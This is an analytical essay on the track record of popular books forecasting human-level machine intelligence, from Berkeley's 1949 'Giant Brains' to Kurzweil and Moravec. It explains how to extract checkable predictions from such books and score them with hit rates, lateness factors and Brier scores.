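# The Track Record of Popular Books That Forecast Machine Minds

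## The books and the world they are graded against

Since the late 1940s, scientists, engineers and philosophers have written books for general readers about machine minds, meaning machines that can do the range of intellectual work a person can, whether or not they are conscious. Some predicted the year one would exist. Others described what it would consist of, how it would work or what it would do to the people around it, and a persistent minority argued that nobody would ever build one. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, and artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced enough that readers can check a good number of the undated claims too.

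The genre is about as old as the electronic computer. Berkeley (1949), in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, described four large calculating machines finished between 1942 and 1946. One of them, ENIAC, did 5,000 additions a second. Nobody could observe a living brain closely enough to say what thinking is, so Edmund Berkeley, an actuary turned computer consultant, defined it by behaviour. He counted adding 12 and 8 as thinking, along with reading a signpost at a fork and choosing a road, and finding an address on a map that someone else drew up. The machines could do the equivalent of each, and he concluded, "A machine, therefore, can think." They had met his test before the book came out, and later authors have mostly set harder ones.

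### Why books make a useful record

Forecasts in books are easier to check than spoken ones because a book has a date and fixed wording. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. The article was careless elsewhere too, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky's actual words to the reporter are probably lost. But anyone can check the second page of his 1967 book *Computation*, where he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

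Books also preserve the argument surrounding a forecast. Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, predicted in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) that machines would be technically able to do any human work within twenty years. This is one of the most quoted predictions in the field. Muehlhauser, who dates the sentence to 1960, presents it with the rest of its paragraph, in which Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as driving earth-movers over rough ground, some kinds of unprogrammed problem-solving and face-to-face service. A grader who reads only the famous sentence will therefore assess a bolder claim than Simon made.

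A book-length argument also shows what a forecast depends on, which a one-line survey answer does not. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, consider uncovering hidden assumptions critical to judging any prediction about AI, because the real disagreements usually lie there. Experts who skip this step tend to talk past one another. Surveys were also rare, and Muehlhauser knew of one in 1972 that asked computer scientists about human-level machines, then of none until 2005. Published forecasts are most of what survives from the three decades in between.

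Berkeley wrote that his book was "intended for everyone", and he had someone count the longer words he used without defining them (fewer than 1,800). According to History of Information's *Edmund Berkeley Publishes "Giant Brains," the First Popular Book on Electronic Computers*, his publisher was then having a surprise commercial success with a much more technical book, Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Claims that reach a large public attract people willing to check them. For example, volunteers have assessed the predictions in one of Ray Kurzweil's books for Armstrong and his co-authors.

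The record has a serious bias. Most early AI researchers published nothing about how fast they expected the field to move, and Muehlhauser suspects that the doubters among them had less reason to write. He also looked at a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Popular books are probably skewed in the same way, towards authors with something startling to predict or deny. Their hit rate (the share of graded predictions that came true) therefore reflects the people who write such books and is a poor guide to what the whole profession believed. Better evidence is scarce. The blog Cold Takes reports that a wide search for systematic studies of how futurists' predictions turned out found little except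 that such records are hard to judge.

### The main books, in waves

People who had worked with the new machines, or on the mathematics behind them, wrote the first of these books. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) explained to the general public what machines might take over and warned against exploiting them selfishly. *God and Golem, Inc.* (Wiener, 1964) discussed machines that learn and compared them to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what the owner asks for, even when the owner meant something else.

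According to Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Simon's and Minsky's books date from those years, as does the first edition of the best-known attack on them, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, though some of the writing around it was more ambitious.

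Authors who extrapolated from hardware revived the larger forecast. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Moravec (1988) predicted that machines would match humans within forty years, in perception and movement as well as reasoning. His next book went further. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of it for applied mathematicians, Case (2000) summarized the book's claim as robots inheriting the earth, the sun, the moon and the stars, and remarked that the history of AI offered little support for it. Since then the genre has split between authors who expect superhuman machines soon, and often see them as a danger, and sceptics who think current methods cannot produce them.

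| Wave | Year | Author and title | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early computing | 1949 | Berkeley, *Giant Brains* | Machines that calculate and choose already think |
| | 1950 | Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings* | Machines can take over work once thought purely human, and selfish owners are the danger |
| | 1964 | Wiener, *God and Golem, Inc.* | Learning machines will pursue the goal as stated, at any cost |
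| Symbolic AI and its critics | 1965 | Simon, *The Shape of Automation* | Machines will soon be able to do any human job, though people will keep some |
| | 1967 | Minsky, *Computation* | A generation will be enough to solve most of AI |
| | 1972 | Dreyfus, *What Computers Can't Do* | Human skill rests on know-how that explicit rules cannot capture |
| | 1976 | Weizenbaum, *Computer Power and Human Reason* | Computers should not make decisions that call for compassion and wisdom |
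| | 1979 | Hofstadter, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | Minds arise from self-referring patterns, which a machine could have too |
| | 1983 | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, *The Fifth Generation* | Machines that reason from expert knowledge will decide economic power, and Japan may build them first |
| Hardware extrapolators | 1988 | Moravec, *Mind Children* | Cheap computing will bring human-equivalent robots within forty years |
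| | 1990 | Kurzweil, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | Machines will take on one mental skill after another and rival people in the next century |
| | 1999 | Moravec, *Robot* | Robots will surpass people in every field and succeed them |
| | 1999 | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Exponential growth in computing leads to human-level machines by 2029 |
| | 2005 | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | People will merge with far greater machine intelligence by 2045 |
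| | 2024 | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Both dates, 2029 and 2045, still stand |
| Physics | 1989 | Penrose, *The Emperor's New Mind* | Human understanding depends on physics that no computer program can reproduce |
| Brain theory | 2004 | Hawkins, *On Intelligence* | The cortex works by remembering and predicting, and intelligent machines will copy it |
| Superintelligence | 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Machines much smarter than people could be impossible to control |
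| | 2016 | Hanson, *The Age of Em* | Copies of human brains will arrive first and run the economy |
| | 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone |
| Recent sceptics | 2019 | Marcus and Davis, *Rebooting AI* | Neural networks alone are too brittle, and trustworthy AI needs common sense |
| | 2021 | Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | No known method lets a machine guess at explanations as people do |
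| | 2022 | Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* | Mathematics rules out a machine with human-level intelligence |

### The technical ideas behind the forecasts

In symbolic AI, the approach that Simon championed and Dreyfus attacked, people write down facts and rules, and the program reasons with them. Its commercial form was the expert system, which held a trade's rules of thumb. The first successful one, R1, configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. A typical rule in such a program is "if the order includes this part, add that cable". The method works only where somebody can state the rules.

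A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights. Each of its simple units adds up its inputs, multiplied by their weights, and passes on a result. Training consists of repeatedly showing the network an example, comparing its output with the desired one, and shifting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rules, and usually nobody can point to the weight that holds a given fact. In 1961, in remarks that Muehlhauser reproduces, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, similarly guessed that machines good at recognising patterns or translating would spread each function over many components, so that no one could say what a single transistor was for. The simulated networks of his day had a few thousand cells at most.

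Machines could learn without neural networks. Wiener discusses a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that improved with experience. A program of this kind scores each legal move on features such as the pieces it would win or lose and the freedom of movement it would leave, then plays the highest-scoring move. A person picks the features and the program learns from experience how much weight to give each one, whereas a modern network also has to find the features.

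Advocates of whole brain emulation avoid the question of how intelligence works by proposing to scan a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Shannon stated the principle and its two difficulties in remarks in 1961. A computer with enough memory can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer can imitate it. But the imitation may run very slowly, and someone must first describe the brain completely, which nobody could do.

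Authors who forecast from hardware count operations, meaning single steps of calculation. ENIAC performed 5,000 additions a second. Moravec set ten trillion calculations a second, two billion times that figure, as the least a robot would need to come near human equivalence. Rates like these measure running compute, the speed required to use a finished program. Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into producing the program. A computer working at Moravec's rate for thirty years would perform about 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros). A company may train a program for months on thousands of chips and then run it on a handful. An author who estimates only the running rate has forecast when hardware could support a mind, but not what it would take to make one.

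### What AI can do in December 2026

The leading systems are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Many work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps while writing and running code or searching for information. By April 2026, the best systems could succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. That figure comes from the evaluation group METR, as cited in Todd's (2026) comparison of 18 months of forecasts with events, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

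AI advanced fastest in mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, the top score rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. That month OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar award. In Todd's words, AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected a wider gap between AI answering hard set questions and having new ideas.

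AI does worse at work that can't be checked automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. When frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers. These are first results, and the three plan to repeat the test with newer models. The mathematical results fit their account, because an open problem calls for new ideas but the proof can still be checked. Robots lag behind the software. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, but Todd finds no large effect yet on employment or total economic output.

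Informed people disagree about whether a machine mind exists, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they dispute the question. Todd thinks AI has arguably passed human-level problem solving in mathematics, one part of intellectual work, but the rejected research papers are evidence that another part is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), to treating AI as something like a separate species. They would class it as a tool with very large effects, like electricity and the internet. The linguist Emily Bender rejects the category itself, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to protein-structure calculators, chess programs and face-matching software.

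Bender's objection is strong against any verdict that "AI" has or hasn't arrived. It is much weaker against a specific forecast, such as Simon's prediction in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In the same talk, he predicted that a computer would write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value, and that machines would one day handle the full range of problems that the human mind can. The chess claim could be graded in 1967, but the last claim is still in dispute, so a grader who treated all three as one forecast would have to leave them all ungraded. Each claim therefore needs to be graded separately, against its own test.

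## How to take a checkable prediction out of a book

Simon made three claims in one talk, but a book can hold dozens, mixed in with arguments, jokes and stories. Few authors say what would prove them wrong, so a grader has to do a lot of work before marking anything true or false. This work is best done in a fixed order. The grader first chooses the books, before finding out how they turned out, because every step is easier to bias once the grader knows the outcome. The grader then copies the exact words, with the page and edition, decides what kind of claim they make, identifies what the claim assumes, and writes a resolution criterion, which is the stated test for whether the prediction counts as true or false. The author should have been able to accept that test on the day the book came out.

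### Choosing the books and copying the words

Some forecasts are famous because they failed, so a grader who starts from well-known quotations will conclude that nearly every forecaster was foolish. Starting from an author's own list of successes will bias the grader the other way. A grader can avoid both biases by choosing books with a rule unrelated to how their forecasts turned out, such as taking every book on machine intelligence that one newspaper reviewed between two dates.

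Armstrong and colleagues had something close to this for dated forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI. The collection leaves out predictions that weren't online, but it is much better than a list of famous quotations. For their detailed case studies, however, Armstrong and colleagues picked five of the most famous AI predictions. Those cases are useful for learning how to assess a forecast, but not for estimating how often forecasts come true.

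Hindsight also affects how we judge a single text. One of the five cases is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Armstrong and colleagues call its predictions wildly inaccurate, but think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time because its authors had built computers and founded parts of the relevant mathematics. A grader should therefore record whether a forecast came true separately from whether it was reasonable when it was made.

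The exact words matter because people keep citing second-hand quotations. Minsky denied making the forecast that *Life* printed in 1970, but Armstrong and colleagues still cite the article on their first page as an example of somebody claiming that AI was just around the corner, and do not mention the denial there.

Minsky's record depends a good deal on which text the grader uses. Suppose, generously, that a machine mind arrived in 2026. The *Life* forecast of three to eight years would then have a lateness factor (the actual wait divided by the predicted wait) between 7 and 19. The sentence in *Computation* would have a factor of about 2, taking "a generation" as 25 to 30 years. Minsky expected too much too soon in either case, but only the magazine's forecast was absurdly early. It would be unfair to hold him to that version, so the grader should attribute the 1967 sentence to Minsky and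 the 1970 one to *Life*.

### Sorting the claims

Armstrong and colleagues count any statement about future AI as a prediction if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible outcome would show it to be wrong. They sort these predictions into four types.

| Type | What the author claims | Example | What has to happen before anyone can grade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | A milestone will arrive by a certain date | Within a decade, AIs will be replacing scientists | The date passes |
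| Scenario | If a condition holds, an outcome will follow | A human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment | The condition comes about |
| Plan | Anyone who follows this method will succeed | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce an AI | Somebody tries it |
| Issue or metastatement | An approach, or the whole field, has a certain problem or property | Building an AI will take a fundamentally new understanding of what knowledge is | Somebody succeeds without it, or finds that it was needed |

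Whether an unfulfilled forecast was wrong can depend on the type of claim. In 1978 Moravec argued in a science fiction magazine that a crash program might reach humanlike performance in as little as ten years by wiring together millions of microprocessors. He describes this in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*. Read as a timeline, the claim failed in 1988. But it was a plan that needed billions of dollars, and nobody funded it. Marking it false would be too harsh, because nobody knows whether it would have worked. However, an author who writes only untried plans can never be marked wrong, which is a reason to publish the number of ungraded claims alongside the hit rate.

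Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish six methods of arriving at a prediction. A forecaster with a causal model derives a result from its causes, as a physicist does from momentum and energy. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone taking the outside view expects AI to behave like similar things, for example to improve exponentially because hard drives and network capacity did. Philosophical arguments start from concepts, and the crudest just declare AI impossible. Expert judgement was the main support for the Dartmouth proposal. Non-expert judgement includes the opinions of eminent physicists and chief executives speaking outside their fields, whom Armstrong and colleagues expect to be no more accurate about AI than anybody else.

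Most forecasts mix these methods. Kurzweil predicted a date for the Singularity, his name for the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life. He grouped biological evolution, technology and computing together (the outside view), built a causal model on that grouping and fed Moore's law into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the resulting date rests mainly on Kurzweil's own expertise. In a simpler example they give, an expert says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed, and uses Moore's law to estimate when that will happen. The reader still has only the expert's word that this speed is enough, even though the date comes from a trend.

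### Arguments that name no date

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible, using a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed how to construct, in any formal system that includes arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system proved G, then G would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove G, which is what G states, so G is true. Lucas held that a person can see that G is true but a machine, being a formal system, can't.

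Nobody can test this conclusion as it stands, because Lucas put no limit on what a machine could do. A computer might outperform every living mathematician and still, on his view, fail to recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence. In such cases, Armstrong and colleagues look for the intuition behind the argument and state the most reasonable falsifiable version of it. Lucas's intuition seems to be that Gödel sentences cause trouble for anyone building an AI, so they extract the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs.

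That is a much weaker claim than the one Lucas made. It could be true even of a machine that does every human job, and disproving it would not refute his conclusion. AI systems had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by late 2026, which makes a crippling difficulty with abstract reasoning hard to believe. But a grader would still have to define "a problem" before marking the claim false. Lucas might also reject the extraction. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider that fatal, since they aim to get something testable out of the philosophical literature, but a score for the extracted claim is little evidence of whether Lucas himself was right.

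The same treatment weakens an argument by Bruce Edmonds, who showed in 2009 that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This result is less of an obstacle to AI than it first appears. It still allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing that anyone was forecasting.

Extraction is easy to abuse. Armstrong and colleagues cite Schopenhauer's satirical handbook of debating tricks, which begins with broadening an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. A grader who dislikes Lucas could extract "computers will never do mathematics" from his paper, while an admirer could extract no prediction.

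### Finding what a claim takes for granted

Lucas's argument also assumes, without saying so, that a real program on a real machine behaves more like an ideal formal system, which has already proved everything it can prove, than like a person. Most of the disagreement about the argument is over this assumption. People function despite being inconsistent, and neither people nor programs can work out every consequence of their premises. Someone who thinks real programs resemble people in this respect can accept Gödel's theorem in full and still expect machine minds.

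Trends are harder to examine because they come with no mechanism to question. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They try this on the economist Robin Hanson, who treated the growth of the brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series from which to predict the date and speed of the next revolution, probably an AI one. Without large coal reserves in Europe, industry could have come much later, and the predicted date would have been different. Moore's law is more robust. It is hard to think of an event, short of the collapse of civilisation, that would have broken it, though it may have needed a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. The test depends on the tester's beliefs about history, so it can show where two people disagree but not which of them is right.

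### Writing the test

A resolution criterion has to state what will happen, by when, and what evidence will settle it. Vague nouns cause most of the trouble. Armstrong and colleagues mention an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and they advise reading that author's paper closely to find out what would count as one and, more importantly, what would not. "Common", "humanlike" and "widely used" need the same care. If the text doesn't make the meaning clear, the grader has to choose a threshold, publish it, and say whether a different choice would change the grade.

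An author's reputation can distort the choice, because admirers tend to read the claims generously. Armstrong and colleagues recommend assessing non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them. When that is impossible, they suggest imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, had made the prediction and seeing whether the assessment changes. This method works just as well for a test written to favor or embarrass a famous expert.

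### What did *Mind Children* predict?

People who have written about Moravec's *Mind Children* disagree over what it predicted, which shows how much depends on these steps. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, published an essay attacking attempts to predict when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. Near the start of the essay, which is an invented dialogue, a character called Moravec says his book predicts strong AI, meaning human-level AI, for about 2010.

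Other sources soon repeated the date as fact. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes the essay as a fictional dialogue, then reports without qualification that Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. Alexander later uses the resulting 22-year gap as evidence about how far ahead forecasters tend to place AI. AGIRecord's *Hans Moravec*, a web page that tracks failed forecasts, lists the prediction as closed and incorrect. It attributes a sentence about computers with humanlike abilities "by around 2010" to the book but gives no page number, so a grader should not use that sentence until someone supplies one.

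Moravec's book itself opens with a later date. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted its first sentence: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." Counted from 1988, the fifty years end in 2038.

The year 2010 does appear in the book, in a forecast about hardware. Commenters who thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec quoted a sentence about the price of ten trillion operations a second, the speed he thought a humanlike machine needed. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. Others cited page 68 and the phrase "human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. Part of the argument was about the wrong text, because one of Moravec's defenders was describing Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the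 human brain?*, a paper published ten years after the book.

Early readers found both a forty-year and a fifty-year forecast in Moravec's book. The physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing it for The New York Review of Books in 1990, took it to mean that practical robots would reach human equivalence in forty years. The Social Science Research Council's description also gives forty years, while a trade listing for the 1990 paperback makes nearly the same claim with fifty. The two figures are compatible if the first such machine appears about ten years before such machines become common.

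Reviewers differed even more about the consequences. Kirkus Reviews said that the robots wouldn't take over and that Moravec preferred symbiosis. A month later, in the *Washington Post* review *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, Perrin (1988) wrote that Moravec expected robots to take over the earth and then the universe. Moravec described a close partnership between people and machines, but he thought it would matter little in the long run whether people remained part of it. A grader relying on either review would miss half of his position.

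Moravec himself later described the forecast in two different ways. In the 1998 preface he wrote that *Mind Children* had scheduled humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years. In Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he remembered predicting ten trillion operations a second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The larger difference between the two recollections is that the first concerns what the machine can do and the second only how fast it runs. Neither price in the sentence that the commenters copied is $10,000, but the figure fits the trend. A fall from $10 million to $1,000 over twenty years is tenfold every five years, which would put the $10,000 machine at about 2025.

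He also gave two accounts of his next book, *Robot*. In the 1998 preface, he projected humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or about 2038. By 2004 he was giving the date for the necessary hardware as about 2030. I see no sign that he was trying to improve his record, and he volunteered in the preface that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 never arrived. But even honest forecasters can misremember their forecasts, so Armstrong and colleagues advise grading only what the author wrote at the time.

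| Reading of *Mind Children* | Falls due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI will exist | About 2010 | False |
| A $10 million supercomputer will do ten trillion operations a second | Before 2010 | True |
| Machines will equal people in reasoning, perceiving and acting | 2028 | Open, with robots well behind |
| Robots with human intelligence will be common | 2038 | Open |

The supercomputer arrived earlier and cost less than Moravec forecast. He reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Macintosh computers together for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. Anyone can check the $1,000 half of the forecast against a price list, but they first have to decide whether he meant 1988 dollars, because prices have more than doubled since then.

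Moravec's date for cheap hardware is a better guide to when he expected humanlike machines than his date for a $10 million computer, so 2010 shouldn't count against him as a failed forecast of AI. He remarked in 2004 that the supercomputers which had passed his threshold were not available for robotics work, and in 1988 and 1998 he tied his forecasts of humanlike machines to computers that an ordinary laboratory could buy. Yudkowsky's reading has some basis, because Moravec's whole forecast assumed that lack of computing power was what held robots back, and the date at which the power became available might therefore seem to be his date for the mind as well. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, another founder of AI, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

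A fair test of the forty-year claim might require at least one robot, by the end of 2028, to match an average adult at reasoning, finding its way around an unfamiliar building and handling the ordinary objects in it. Moravec would have had little reason to object to that test in 1988. Testing the fifty-year claim requires a number for "common", and one robot per hundred households would be defensible. A language model that can prove theorems but can't handle physical objects would not meet either test.

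Some passages shouldn't be scored. Penrose's main complaint about *Mind Children* was that Moravec didn't separate established science from speculation. Moravec suggests that future computers might bring back everyone who has ever lived, because "it might be fun". Penrose thought this physically impossible, since no computer could reconstruct the past in such detail. Whether or not he was right, a grader can leave the passage out because it is a daydream. Moravec also describes a robot surgeon replacing the reader's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, while the reader presses a button to compare each simulated part with the original. This passage is different because he thought the procedure would work. Without the story, it is a plan for moving a mind into a computer. Moravec gave no date for it, and nobody has tried it.

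## How to score a whole book, with Kurzweil as the test case

A grader can assess the claims in *Mind Children* one at a time, because only a handful have dates. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has so many dated claims that it needs an overall score. Kurzweil, who invented reading machines for the blind and speech-recognition software, described 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense. Graders have found more than 270 separate statements about 2009 and 2019. They agree about most of what happened, but the hit rates they have given his predictions range from 7 to 94 per cent.

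### The measures

The hit rate, or share of graded predictions that came true, is easy to calculate, but it counts a prediction that came true a year late the same as one that never will.

The lateness factor separates those two cases. If an author predicts in 2000 that shops will sell laundry-folding robots by 2010, and the robots go on sale in 2025, the factor is 25 years divided by 10, or 2.5. For a claim that is still unfulfilled, the grader can give only a minimum factor, and a claim that never comes true has no factor at all. An average over only the fulfilled claims therefore makes an author's predictions look less late than they were.

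Forecasts that come with probabilities allow a better measure, the Brier score. The grader writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts it from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used Brier scores to compare language models with people on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users give probabilities.

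Popular books almost never give probabilities for their forecasts, and a grader who fills them in can change the score greatly by choosing different ones. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, mentions a study that judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* accurate. Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be 90 to 95 per cent confident. At 90 per cent, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50 per cent throughout. If they were only about 45 per cent confident, their score would also be about 0.25. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, considers the Brier score inappropriate for predictions like these, though he thinks cruder, more subjective grades can still be informative. For most books, then, a grader has only the hit rate and, where the forecasts have dates,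 the lateness factor.

### One author, six scores

The most careful grading of the 2009 statements comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who split them into 172 separate statements and sent the list in random order to nine volunteers. Each volunteer graded at least ten, and one graded all 172. Of their 531 verdicts, 146 (27 per cent) were "true", 82 (15 per cent) "weakly true", 73 (14 per cent) "weakly false" and 172 (32 per cent) "false". In the other 58 cases (11 per cent), the volunteer couldn't classify the statement. "True" and "weakly true" verdicts together make up 43 per cent of the total.

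A second group, volunteers on the website Youtopia, was harsher. They rated 30 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false (Armstrong, 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). Their work was not randomised or blinded, so it deserves less weight.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 assessors, 24 of whom graded the whole list. This time about half of the 3,078 verdicts were plainly "false", and only about 12 per cent were plainly "true". The assessors agreed perfectly on just five statements, all about virtual reality, which they judged false. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. He had also predicted that a fully convincing simulated environment that people could feel all around them would be widely available,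 and that many would prefer virtual sex even with a human partner nearby. The assessors gave their best mark to his statement that the human underclass would still be an issue.

Kurzweil has graded his own predictions at least twice. In January 2010 a blogger listed seven of his predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 more would come true within a few years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* counts both groups as correct to get 94.4 per cent. By October, Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) listed 147 predictions, with 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His admirers still quote the 86 per cent that comes from adding the first two groups.

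The programmer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest score, 7 per cent. He judged that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were true. He took the predictions from a Wikipedia list covering several of Kurzweil's works, because one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited that list in support of the 86 per cent figure.

| Grader | Statements | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108, for 2009 | Correct, or expected within a few years | 94% |
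| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | Correct, or expected within a couple of years | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 43% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| 34 assessors | 105, for 2019 | True or weakly true in 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | 59, for 1985 to 2019 | True as written | 7% |

Kurzweil is not the only futurist to give his own forecasts high marks. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist rates his forecasts from the 1990s as 66 per cent correct and 22 per cent essentially correct.

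### Where the difference comes from

Part of the difference comes from how the graders divided the text. Kurzweil's second list had 39 more statements than his first but only 25 more correct ones, so his score fell from 94 to 86 per cent. Armstrong's team found 172 statements about the same year in the same book. In one, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel, and in the next, that local roads were still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil scores one out of two if these are separate claims, but zero out of one if the second only qualifies the first.

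Grading a compound prediction as a single claim usually hurts Kurzweil, because he tends to put a safe claim and a daring one in the same sentence. For example, he wrote that computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings and pins through credit cards to thin books. Luu marked Wikipedia's version of this prediction false because only the book-sized computers existed. Grading each of the four sizes separately would have given Kurzweil one correct prediction. Before recruiting the volunteers, Armstrong graded ten predictions himself and found five at least partly true. Another reader graded the same ten, required every part of a prediction to be right, and gave Kurzweil a score of 10 to 20 per cent. That reader added that grading sentence by sentence would have raised the score.

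Software doesn't consistently separate one prediction from the next. When Spicer asked a language model to extract the predictions from a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov, it found between 6 and 17 on different runs, even with settings that should have kept its results consistent. A newer model found between 12 and 17.

Tolerance on dates affects the score less than the argument about it suggests. Kurzweil points out that his book made predictions for decades, not single years, so he counts predictions as correct if they were a year or two away from coming true. Without this allowance, the score he gives himself falls from 86 per cent to 78. He takes a similar view of his $20,000 bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. If one passed in 2033, he concedes, he would lose the money, but he would still call his vision essentially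 correct. The nine volunteers were also lenient, since they accepted anything that had come true by 2011, and their score was still only 43 per cent.

Most of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers must therefore come from how they read his words. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct, partly because people clip iPods to their blouses and one range of jackets has up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He had also said that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to twelve, he counts the printer on the desk, and he expects chips with several processors to make up the rest. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. IEEE Spectrum found that they were a niche product, which one market survey expected to reach only about 6 per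 cent of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015. Kurzweil defended the prediction by saying that most chips made for certain sensors already used the technique.

He has a point about hindsight, because portable computers were heavy in the 1990s and a reader in 2010 could easily forget how odd a wearable one had sounded. But if "commonly" means only that some company sells the product, the prediction was far less interesting in 1999 than it looked.

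Then there is the middle of the scale. The same 531 verdicts on 2009 give quite different scores under two defensible rules:

| Rule | Calculation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only "true" counts, out of all verdicts | 146 ÷ 531 | 27% |
| "True" and "weakly true" count, and unclassifiable verdicts drop out | (146 + 82) ÷ (531 − 58) | 48% |

Both rows are based on the same volunteers' verdicts, so a headline writer could cite the same study to report that Kurzweil was wrong nearly three times out of four or that he was right about half the time.

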